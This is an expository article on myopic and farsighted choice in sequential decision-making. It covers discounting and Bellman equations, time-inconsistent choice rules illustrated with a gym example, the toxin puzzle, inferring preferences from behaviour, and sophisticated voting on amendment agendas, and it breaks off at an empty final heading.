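# Myopic and farsighted choice in agents trained by sequential reward

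## Sequential choice and what "locally best" can mean

Sequential choice is choice in several steps, where an action now changes what the agent can get or do later. Examples include saving for retirement, playing chess, amending a bill in parliament and steering a robot through a building. Economists, philosophers, voting researchers and computer scientists all study it, each with their own vocabulary.

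One simple rule for such problems is to take the locally best option, meaning the one that ranks highest at each step. Whether this rule is short-sighted depends on what the ranking measures. An agent that ranks options only by the reward of the present step chooses myopically. An agent that ranks them by everything it expects to follow also takes the top option at each step, but under certain conditions it ends up with the best possible plan. Outside those conditions, a series of choices that each look sensible can turn out badly. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns poorly even though each choice in it seems well suited to them.

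### States, rewards and returns

A decision tree represents a sequential problem as branching paths. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses an action or chance determines the branch, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete course of events. Trees grow quickly, so theorists usually merge nodes from which exactly the same things can happen. Each remaining node represents a state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what comes next.

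*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (David Blackwell, 1962) sets out the problem in a form that is still standard. At regular intervals, say once a day, someone observes which of finitely many states a system is in and chooses one of finitely many actions. The state and action together determine the immediate income and the probability of each possible next state. A unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ today, where the discount factor β is at least 0 and less than 1. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical scores for its actions rather than from examples of correct ones, uses the same model, called a Markov decision process. Its term for income is "reward", and its symbol for the discount factor is γ.

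The return of a sequence of events is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step until it arrives. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum, which is finite if the sequence is sure to end but can grow without limit if it isn't. Discounting prevents this. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

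A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation (or a probability to each action, if the agent randomises). Once a policy is fixed, every state has a value, the return the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything chance might do, starting in state s, with the policy making every choice. A second quantity describes a single action a in state s:

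Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

The agent receives the reward r immediately, s′ is the state the action leads to, and the policy chooses the actions from there on. Q is the action's continuation value, which is the return expected after the action, given how later choices will be made. That condition matters a good deal, as a small example shows.

### A two-step example

An agent chooses between A and B. Option A pays 3 now and nothing afterwards. Option B pays 1 now and leads to one more choice, between 5 and 0. There is no discounting for the moment. The "locally best" first action then depends on the measure:

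| What the agent ranks by | A | B | Locally best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of this step | 3 | 1 | A |
| Return, if it will later take the 5 | 3 | 6 | B |
| Return, if it will later toss a coin | 3 | 3.5 | B |
| Return, if it will later take the 0 | 3 | 1 | A |

Every row describes an agent that picks its top-ranked option. The agent in the last row is farsighted. It foresees that it will waste the second choice, so it takes the 3.

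Discounting can also lead an agent to choose A. If the agent will take the 5 with probability p, the value of B is 1 + 5pγ, which exceeds 3 only when pγ is above 0.4. An agent with γ = 0.3 therefore picks A even if it is certain to take the 5 later. This choice is correct given its discount factor, which gives little weight to the next step's reward.

Computer scientists call any procedure "greedy" if it takes the top option by some local measure. The word misleads because a greedy policy isn't necessarily myopic. It is myopic if the measure is immediate reward, but optimal in the long run if the measure is the best achievable continuation value, which already includes future rewards.

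### Working backwards

Backward induction finds the best achievable values by solving the final choices first, replacing each with its value, and repeating this one step earlier until it reaches the root. In the example, the last choice is between 5 and 0, so its value is 5. The first choice is then between 3 and 1 + 5, so B is better.

The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts the same idea into one line. For an optimal policy, in every state,

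V(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

The value of a state is the value of the best action there, and the value of that action is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This equation rests on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state. With finitely many states and γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation, but it can be hard to compute. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, too many for any computer to list, so practical methods approximate the values.

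Backward induction builds an optimal policy from scratch, while the one-shot deviation principle makes it easier to check an existing one. The principle applies to a policy that covers every node of a finite tree. It states that if changing the action at any single node, with the rest of the policy fixed, never improves the return from that node onwards, then changing the actions at several nodes together won't help either. According to the lecture notes *More On Extensive Form Games*, David Blackwell first formulated the principle in 1965 for problems with one decision-maker.

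"At any node" includes nodes that the policy never reaches. For example, the policy "take A; if ever faced with the second choice, take 0" looks stable at the root, because switching to B alone lowers the return from 3 to 1. But at the second node, which this agent never reaches, switching from 0 to 5 gains 5. The policy therefore fails the test, as it should, because B followed by 5 yields a return of 6.

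Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, prove the principle for games as well as for single agents. Suppose some change of plan beats the policy from some node. Among all such changes, take one that alters the action at the fewest nodes, and consider the latest node it alters. From there on, the new plan and the old policy differ in only one action. If that alteration brought no gain at that node, the agent could undo it and still have a winning change with fewer alterations, which contradicts the choice of a change with the fewest. So the last alteration must be an improvement by itself, which is the kind of single change the test checks for.

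A policy that no single change of action would improve in any state satisfies the Bellman equation, because its own action has the highest Q in every state, with Q computed from that same policy. The same test can be used to improve a policy. If we compute Q for the current policy and switch to the action with the highest Q in every state, the new policy is at least as good everywhere, and strictly better somewhere unless the old one was already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so repeating this step must eventually stop, and it can only stop at an optimal policy.

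In infinite problems, the principle needs one more assumption, that the distant future matters little enough. *More On Extensive Form Games* gives a counterexample in which a single player chooses a or b at every step forever, and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The policy "always b" earns 0, and switching to a at any finite number of steps still earns 0, yet "always a" earns 1. Discounting bounded rewards guarantees the assumption. If a change of plan brings a gain, the part of the gain beyond a distant enough step is then negligible, so changing only the finitely many steps before it captures most of the gain, and the finite argument applies.

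### When local choice is enough, and when it fails

For a single agent with correct continuation values and time-consistent preferences, local choice is globally optimal. Preferences are time-consistent if they do not reverse merely because time passes. Exponential discounting, which Blackwell used, has this property because each passing step multiplies the weight of every remaining reward by the same factor, leaving their ranking unchanged. No other discounting scheme has it. Skalse and Abate (2025) restate that older result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They also prove that, under exponential discounting, a policy is optimal if the agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, or chooses based on a correct forecast of its own later choices. A policy that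 meets any one of these conditions meets all three.

Each condition in that result can fail, and the failures are not alike.

The continuation values may be wrong. If an agent has learned from experience to value the second choice in the example at 1, it values B at 2 and takes A. It then never returns to B, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. This is why learning programs usually try seemingly worse actions now and then.

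Alternatively, the agent may look only a limited number of steps ahead. In one version, which Skalse and Abate call bounded planning, rewards up to n steps away count in full and later ones count for nothing. With n = 1 the agent solves the two-step example correctly, but if an empty step is added before the 5, it takes A. Because the horizon moves with the agent, its preferences can also reverse. If the same agent is offered a reward of 1 one step from now or 5 two steps from now, it prefers the 1, since the 5 is beyond its horizon. One step later, the 5 is within the horizon and the agent prefers it. Chess programs avoid much of this trouble by estimating the value of the positions where their search stops, and if those estimates were perfect, searching one step ahead would be enough.

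Preferences may shift for reasons unrelated to limited foresight, as when a person prefers a larger, later reward from a distance but a smaller one once it is close. Preferences that never change can also form a cycle. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may permanently move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each next setting to the present one, yet he would much rather stop at 0 than at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. If he follows his preference between neighbouring settings every week, he ends in agony. No assignment of values to the settings could represent his preferences, because the values would have to rise at every step and still end lower than they began. Majority preferences can form the same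 kind of cycle even when no single voter's preferences do.

When a problem involves other players, the value of an action depends on what they will do, which depends on what they expect. Game theorists extend backward induction to this case with subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every choice is best from that point on, given all the others. The one-shot test still works when applied to each player separately, but it no longer guarantees a good result. In the centipede game, two players alternate, and each can either take the larger share, which ends the game, or pass. In the version in *More On Extensive Form Games*, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 0 if the first takes immediately, and each gets 100 if both always pass. But the last mover can get 101 by taking, so he takes. The other player foresees this and takes one turn earlier, for 100 instead of 99.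 The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player takes immediately. Every choice is locally best and correctly forecast, yet the players get 2 and 0 when each could have had 100. The same notes call backward induction a "problematic argument" here, and show that if each player might, with some small probability, be someone who always passes, then even calculating players pass at first in a long enough game.

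Last, the agent may have no complete ranking to apply. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham must either obey God and sacrifice Isaac or refuse and save him. Suppose neither option is better and they are not equally good either. It is then permissible for Abraham to set out for the mountain, and also permissible for him to turn back at the foot of it. But setting out and then turning back is worse than never having left, because the trust between father and son has suffered. Two permissible steps have led Abraham to a worse outcome than he could have had, and he had no continuation value he could have used to avoid it.

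### Training, behaviour and computation

In agents that learn, "myopic" can describe how training assigns credit, the choices the trained agent makes, or the calculation that produces those choices. One of these can be myopic while another is not.

In the two-step example, a trainer can credit the choice of B with 1, its own reward, or with 6, the return it led to. Training is myopic if it never credits an action with the rewards of later steps. The label describes the training, not the agent. If a supervisor foresees the later reward of 5 and therefore scores B at 6 immediately, the agent can learn to pick B even though no later reward entered its training.

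The choice of B also reveals little about how the agent made it. The agent may have searched the tree. It may instead have a stored table that lists 3 for A and 6 for B, in which case it can choose B without predicting what follows, because the learning process already included the later step in those values. Or it may copy another agent that picks B.

An observer who sees only A cannot tell why the agent chose it either. The agent might care only about the present step, discount steeply, underrate the second choice, or expect to waste it. Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They consider agents that discount in any way and are more likely to pick actions they rank higher. In nearly every problem that is sure to end, there are two reward functions under which such an agent would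 behave identically, but which have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is an agent that weights the next step exactly as the exponential discounter would. More data would not help an observer distinguish the two reward functions, because they produce the same behaviour.

Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a game in which myopic and farsighted calculation lead to the same actions. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of several cities in turn. It earns 5 in a city where the competitor stays out, 2 where it accepts an entrant, and 0 where it fights one. A myopic store accepts every entrant because 2 is more than 0. A store that reasons backwards from the last city also accepts every entrant. It will certainly accept in the last city, so fighting in the second-to-last would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first city. To tell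 the two stores apart, an observer would have to change the game so that the immediate payoff and the continuation value favour different actions.

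## Four ways to choose when preferences change over time

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use this example in *Time Consistent Discounting* to show that a plan can be best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

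Hyperbolic discounting reproduces the pattern. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the $100 is worth 100/31 (about 3.23) when it is 30 days away, and the $110, which comes a day later, is worth 110/32 (about 3.44). When the $100 is available immediately, the values are 100 and 55. According to Skalse and Abate, extensive behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes humans and other animals better than exponential discounting does.

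An agent that discounts in this way will sometimes make plans that it later wants to drop. A resolute agent keeps to the plan anyway, a naive agent doesn't expect its preferences to change, a sophisticated agent expects the change and takes it into account when planning, and a myopic agent doesn't plan ahead.

### The definitions

A discount function d gives the weight d(t) to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. A history ξ is everything that has happened so far, and |ξ| is the number of steps it took. Skalse and Abate define their rules with a value function whose discounting can start late:

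V(π, ξ, n) = E[ d(n)r₁ + d(n+1)r₂ + d(n+2)r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow the history ξ if the policy π determines every choice. With n = 0, the next reward counts in full, as it does for an agent that evaluates its options anew. With n = |ξ|, every reward keeps the weight it had at the start.

A policy π is resolute if there is no policy π′ and no history ξ for which

V(π′, ξ, |ξ|) > V(π, ξ, |ξ|)

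Whatever has happened so far, a resolute agent does what is best according to the weights it started with. This condition covers every history, so the agent still responds to chance events, but it never updates those weights.

A policy π is naive if, after every history ξ, each action it might take is one that some policy π* maximizing V(π*, ξ, 0) might also take. A naive agent finds the best plan under its present weights and takes the first step. At the next step it repeats the calculation with the weights counted from that step. It doesn't take into account whether it will follow the rest of the plan.

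A policy π is sophisticated if, after every history ξ, each action a it might take maximises

Q(π, ξ, a) = E[ d(0)r₁ + d(1)r₂ + d(2)r₃ + … ]

where the agent takes a now and follows π from then on. The agent uses its present weights, as the naive one does, but it combines them with a correct forecast of its own later choices.

A policy is myopic if each action it might take has the highest expected immediate reward, E[r₁]. This is the same as weighting the rewards 1, 0, 0 and so on. With those weights, naive and sophisticated choice are myopic too.

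Sophisticated choice applies the one-shot deviation test at every node, using that node's own weights. A policy passes if changing the action at any single node, with the rest of the policy fixed, brings no gain by that node's weights. If the weights shift over time, passing the test no longer guarantees that the policy is optimal, because a change that brings no gain by the weights at its own node may still bring a gain by an earlier node's weights.

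Economists who write about changing tastes often call the naive chooser "myopic", and other authors use the word for anyone who discounts the future heavily. Neither kind of chooser is myopic in the sense defined above, since both take later rewards into account.

### The gym example

Skalse and Abate illustrate the three farsighted rules with an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30. The discount function is 1/(1 + t), so the rewards at the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

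At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and its benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home.

The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. When it reaches the second choice, it still uses the weights 1/2 and 1/3, which make exercising worth −8 + 10 = 2. The naive agent buys the membership because it intends to exercise, but then goes home, which is the worst of the three results. The sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise and that buying would only lose it 1, so it goes home without buying.

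The myopic agent also goes home at once, because 0 is more than −1. In this tree it behaves just like the sophisticated agent, even at the second choice, where both would go home. An observer can tell them apart by making exercise less unpleasant. If exercising gives an immediate reward of −10 instead of −16, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 5 + 10 = 4 from the start, and exercising is still worth −10 + 15 = 5 after the purchase. All the farsighted agents now buy and exercise, while the myopic agent still goes home.

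| Rule | Exercise costs 16 | Exercise costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises (1) | Buys, exercises (4) |
| Naive | Buys, goes home (−1) | Buys, exercises (4) |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once (0) | Buys, exercises (4) |
| Myopic | Goes home at once (0) | Goes home at once (0) |

The numbers in brackets are values from the start. More generally, if exercise costs c, the full plan is worth 9 − c/2 at the start, and exercising is worth 15 − c after the purchase. The farsighted rules disagree only when c is between 15 and 18. Below that range they all lead to the gym, and above it every agent goes home. In this example, a change of preference matters only if exercise is unpleasant enough to put the agent off when it is imminent but not when it is a step away.

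### When the rules agree

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained why only exponential discounting avoids the problem. He considered a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and who knows everything about the future, including their own tastes. The consumer might give more weight to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. But if the weight depends on how far away the date is, it changes every day, and the plan may change with it. Under exponential discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case", the weights still change but the plan stays the same.

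The result assumes that weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter also let them depend on the agent's age. They prove a more general condition, that the weights an agent applies at any age must be a constant multiple of the weights it gave the same dates at the start. An agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones meets this condition, even though it doesn't discount exponentially.

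Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated choice coincide under exponential discounting. Under other discount functions, they differ both in the choices they lead to and in what the agent needs to know. Skalse and Abate show that deterministic policies of all three kinds exist in every problem with a fixed maximum length, but a resolute agent may need to know how long ago it started. In their example, an agent in a certain state can have 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it started there, the values are 2 and 3/2, so it should take the 2. If it started two steps earlier, the original weights give 2/3 and 3/4, so it should wait for the 3. No policy that depends only on the present state can be resolute in both cases. Naive and sophisticated policies can always depend only on the present state, because the agent's fresh weights are the same whenever it arrives.

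There can also be several sophisticated policies with different values. Skalse and Abate describe a crossroads where the agent can turn right and receive 1/2, or turn left and then choose between 1 immediately and 2 one step later. With the discount function 1/(1 + t), both options are worth 1 when the agent reaches the second choice, so it is indifferent. From the crossroads, however, the first is worth 1/2 and the second 2/3. An agent that would wait for the 2 therefore prefers to turn left, while an agent that would take the 1 is indifferent between the turns. Both "always turn left, then wait" and "always turn right, but take the 1 if at the second choice" are sophisticated. An even mixture of the two is not, because it turns right half the time even though turning left is worth 7/12 under the mixture, which is more than 1/2.

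So sophisticated agents, unlike naive and resolute ones, don't always have a single correct table of action values. Skalse and Abate avoid this by having the agent choose with equal probability among tied actions, which leaves exactly one policy in any problem with a fixed maximum length.

If a task has no maximum length, even a sophisticated agent that always uses the same rule in the same state may have to randomise. In another of their examples, an agent at a fork can take a small reward and probably return to the fork, or set off towards a large reward many steps away. If it will always take the small reward on later visits, taking it now is worth about 3.0 and setting off is worth 3.3, so it should set off. If it will set off on its next visit, taking the small reward first is worth about 4.1, so it should delay. The agent would therefore depart from either fixed choice, so it has to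 choose each option with some probability.

### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can lose a lot of reward because its preferences reverse. In their example, an agent can take a prize once, and the prize grows while the agent waits. It is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one and ignores all later steps.

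A naive agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never takes the prize. An agent with exponential discounting eventually stops waiting, because the prize grows ever more slowly. At γ = 0.9, it takes 3/4 at the third step.

With the same short horizon, a sophisticated agent does much better than a naive one. If it expects to take the prize at the next step, it prefers to wait. If it expects to wait at the next step, waiting now brings no reward within its horizon, so it takes the prize now. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two policies that fit this reasoning, one that takes the prize at odd steps and yields 1/2, and one that takes it at even steps and yields 2/3. If the agent can choose between them at the start, it will prefer the second.

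Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble of this kind seems rare, presumably because most strategic games don't reward waiting in this way. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss, measured by the original weights, is at most roughly the total change in the weights over the steps that matter. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function and cutting it off at a great enough depth are therefore harmless.

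### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

Strotz derived sophisticated choice from two premises. The first is that what is rational depends on present preferences, so it is irrational to follow a plan because it was once the best if it no longer is. The second is that an agent who foresees abandoning such plans should treat a plan as available only if it will carry it out. The agent should therefore choose the best plan among those it will follow, a strategy Strotz called "consistent planning".

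Strotz thought that precommitment, or restricting one's own later options, was better still when it was possible. Suppose the gym charges members a penalty of 2 if they go home without exercising. After the purchase, exercising is worth −1 and going home −2, so the sophisticated agent exercises and never pays the penalty. At the start, the plan is now worth 1 to the agent instead of 0, so it would pay up to 1 for a contract that included the penalty. A naive agent would pay nothing for the contract, because it already expects to exercise. Strotz's real examples were Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people didn't precommit more often because they were uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and wanted to keep their options open.

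Critics of sophisticated choice object that it can lead to worse outcomes. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent gets 0 and the resolute one gets 1. A sophisticated agent can even do worse than a naive one. Suppose an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t) can collect a single prize at one of four steps, where the prize is worth 5, 9, 16 and 31 in turn. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards. At the third step it would take 16, because the 31 is worth only 15.5 from there. At the second step it would therefore take 9, since the 16 is worth only 8. At the first step it takes 5, because the 9 is worth only 4.5. A naive agent would plan to wait for the 31, then change its mind at the third step and take 16.

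The naive agent waits for the 31 until the third step, then changes its mind and takes 16. Seen from the first step, that 16 is worth 5.33, which is more than the sophisticated agent's 5. The resolute agent waits for the 31, which is worth 7.75 from the first step. In this case, the sophisticated agent takes the smallest prize because it correctly anticipates its own impatience.

Foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100, and after three trades he has C and $97. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each attractive but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others, has shown that such an agent can lose money even if he knows every offer in advance.

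The reason is easy to see if a dealer is certain to visit three times, each time offering the next computer in the cycle. Alex knows he will accept the last offer, whatever he owns by then. If he refuses the first offer, his later choices will leave him with A and $98. If he accepts, they will leave him with C and $97, which he prefers. So he accepts, knowing he will end up with the computer he already has. Resolute choice doesn't give an answer here because each of the four possible outcomes is worse than one of the others, so no plan is best.

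According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that an agent's way of deliberating, rather than each separate action, should serve its concerns as well as possible. In some problems, an agent that always picks the action that serves its concerns best does worse than one that is willing to keep to a plan. They conclude that rationality requires an agent to keep to a plan it did well to adopt, even when another action would now serve it better.

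Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the standard test of this argument. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and if you have the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon drinking it will bring only illness. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't drink, so it can't form the intention and gets nothing. McClennen and Gauthier think that a rational agent can form the intention, collect the money and then drink the toxin.

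The puzzle is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, even though resolute and sophisticated agents choose differently in it and nobody's discounting has changed. The theorem is about rewards that depend on states and actions. The billionaire pays for an intention, so the reward depends on what the agent's policy would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

Many philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank, and reject the argument for that reason. One can also accept that resoluteness is useful but deny that it makes each resolute action rational. In a case from Derek Parfit, Moe takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't gain anything by threatening his children. Taking the drug is rational, but what Moe does under its influence isn't. McClennen and Gauthier have to explain how keeping to an unattractive plan differs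 from acting under the drug's influence. They answer that a resolute agent doesn't need to impair its reasoning, because sound reasoning already takes the agent's plans into account.

Michael Bratman defends a more limited form of resoluteness. He thinks planners are under a general rational pressure to keep to an unproblematic plan, and that they should consider whether they would later regret abandoning it. This supports saving for retirement despite daily temptations, since the saver would regret the result of repeated exceptions. It also gives an agent with incomplete preferences, such as Abraham on his way to the mountain, a reason not to turn back. It seems to give no reason to drink the toxin, because someone who keeps the money and skips the illness has little to regret. In later work, Bratman suggests that an agent may be under rational pressure to change its present preference,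 in which case keeping to the plan no longer means acting against what it prefers.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential. Someone who takes a break from an important memo can always browse the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but must stop at some point. On their view, the person only needs to pass up what would be best at that moment often enough to finish the memo, whether or not they stop at a planned time. This works for goals that depend on many small choices, but it helps less in the gym example, where everything depends on one choice.

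Much of the disagreement is about whose assessment counts. Going to the gym is worth 1 by the resolute agent's original weights and −1 by its weights at the gym door, and the formal definitions don't favour either set. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate until he dies and the next takes over. If earlier and later selves are that separate, the later one has little reason to carry out the earlier one's wishes. The case for resoluteness is stronger if they are one person with lasting concerns. Strotz concluded that the usual idea of respecting a consumer's own choices had no clear meaning here. He still trusted people to decide how much to save for the rest of their lives if the plan began a couple of years later, so that none of its dates was close enough to tempt them.

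The dispute is also partly empirical, because a plan to exercise is worthless to an agent that can't keep to it, however good the philosophical case for keeping to it. The sophisticated agent assumes in its forecast that its later preferences will determine what it does. An agent that could correctly predict that it would stick to its plan would have no reason to avoid the gym.

### Inferring the rule from behaviour

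An observer can tell all four rules apart in the two gym problems because the rewards and the discount function are known. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer the rule when those were unknown as well. Their simulated agents choose routes through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. The agents discount hyperbolically and usually pick the option they value most. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how they predict their own later choices. When predicting a choice d steps ahead, the naive agent assumes it will still discount from today, while the sophisticated agent assumes its discounting will restart at that point.

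In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her route makes sense if she is naive, but little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch of the doughnut chain was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

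Evans and colleagues then worked backwards from routes, using a program that calculated how probable each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and decision rule was. From Alice's route, it inferred that she was either naive or choosing very erratically. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour had several possible explanations. She might have been avoiding temptation, for example, or heading for a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed.

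People drew similar conclusions, but what they knew beforehand affected which explanation they preferred. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a second experiment, 31 participants explained a route like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's, without seeing any earlier trips. These participants more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better. The program also gave these explanations more weight, because even a naive or sophisticated agent would take such routes only if its preferences fell within a narrow range.

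In a final test, a single agent made three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, despite the more frequent doughnut trips, because temptation could explain those trips and a successful detour could explain the café trip. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people generally reason this way. Agreement between the program and human judges also can't show that either identified the agent's true preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

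## Sincere and sophisticated voting in a sequence of votes

Committees often choose among several options by holding a series of two-way votes, a procedure voting theorists call a binary agenda. In one common form, the amendment agenda, members vote on two options at a time and the majority winner faces the next option. The US Congress and the Canadian parliament do roughly this when they vote first on whether to amend a bill and then on whether to pass the winning version.

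A member can vote sincerely, choosing whichever of the two options she prefers at each stage, which is myopic choice applied to voting. She can instead vote sophisticatedly, by working out the final outcome each result would lead to and voting for the result whose outcome she prefers. This resembles sophisticated choice by a single agent, except that she mostly has to predict how other people will vote.

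### One committee, two results

Three voters have to choose between a, b and c.

| Voter | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

The first vote is a against b, and the second is the winner against c. We can think of c as the present law, b as a bill to change it and a as an amended version of the bill.

If everyone votes sincerely, a beats b because voters 1 and 3 choose it. Then c beats a with the support of voters 2 and 3, so the law stays as it is. Without the amendment, the original bill would have passed, because voters 1 and 2 both prefer b to c. Politicians call an amendment that defeats a bill this way a killer amendment.

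Backward induction starts with the second vote. If a survives the first vote, c will win the second. If b survives, b will win. The first vote, between a and b, therefore decides whether the final winner is c or b. Voter 1 prefers b to c, so she votes for b even though a is her favorite. Voter 2 also votes for b, and voter 3 votes for a because that leads to c, so b wins.

| Voter | How she ranks the sincere result, c | How she ranks the sophisticated result, b |
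|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last | Second |
| 2 | Second | First |
| 3 | First | Last |

Looking ahead changes only voter 1's vote in the first ballot, so the outcome depends entirely on whether she looks ahead. If she does, voter 2 gets her favourite by voting sincerely, and voter 3 loses the most but has no better vote to cast.

Voter 3 could do better if she could commit to her final vote in advance. Suppose she promises voter 1 that she will support a in the final vote. If voter 1 believes her, both vote for a twice and a wins. Voter 1 likes a best, and voter 3 prefers it to b. But in the final vote voter 3 prefers c to a, and nothing holds her to the promise. A sophisticated voter 1 foresees this and votes for b. Like the agent in the toxin puzzle, voter 3 would gain from being resolute, but only if others can count on it.

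### Solving the votes

Robin Farquharson was the first to use game theory to analyse strategic behaviour in agendas. He finished *Theory of Voting* in 1958, but it didn't appear as a book until 1969. His method was to eliminate weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never gives the voter a worse outcome, whatever the other voters do, and sometimes gives a better one.

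In the example, a strategy specifies how to vote between a and b, between a and c if a survives, and between b and c if b survives. Each voter therefore has eight strategies. Nothing follows the final vote, so voting there for the option one likes less can never help and sometimes hurts. This rules out six strategies, leaving two that are sincere in the final vote and differ only in the first.

Voter 2 should vote for b no matter how the others behave, because she will get at least c if b survives and c at best if a survives. Voters 1 and 3 can't decide yet. Voter 1 would be right to vote for a if the others might let a win the final.

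The second round of elimination removes that possibility, because everyone now expects sincere final votes. A vote for a can only help c win, and a vote for b can only help b win. Voter 1 therefore discards her vote for a, voter 3 discards her vote for b, and b wins.

Any option can win if the only requirement is that no voter could gain by changing her own strategy. If all three voted for a in every ballot that included it, for example, a would win by three votes to none, and no single voter could change that. The same is true of every other option. Even subgame perfect equilibrium therefore rules out no option, and a prediction is possible only because dominated strategies are excluded.

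Eliminating strategies by hand gets laborious as agendas grow. McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, treated the procedure as a game in stages, which backward induction can solve. Backward induction replaces each possible last vote with its majority winner. In effect, one imaginary voter with the majority's preferences makes every choice. In the example, her preferences are cyclic, since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, just like those of Alex, who kept paying to swap his computer. Backward induction still works because each ballot offers her only two outcomes, and a cycle needs at least three.

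In games where players move one at a time and no relevant ties occur, repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies leads to the same outcome as backward induction. In *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, Guarino (2023) traces the proof to a 1979 paper by Hervé Moulin. Rochet wrote a correct proof in 1980 but can no longer find the paper. Gretlein found two problems in Moulin's proof in 1982 and corrected them in 1983.

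Forward induction means inferring players' plans from their past moves. For example, a voter might reason that a colleague who gave up alternative a in the first ballot must have had a purpose. Guarino shows that in binary agendas decided by majority vote, a procedure based on this reasoning also selects the sophisticated outcome. The procedure requires voters to know each other's rankings, but not how strongly the others feel or how willing they are to take risks.

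### What sophisticated voting can select

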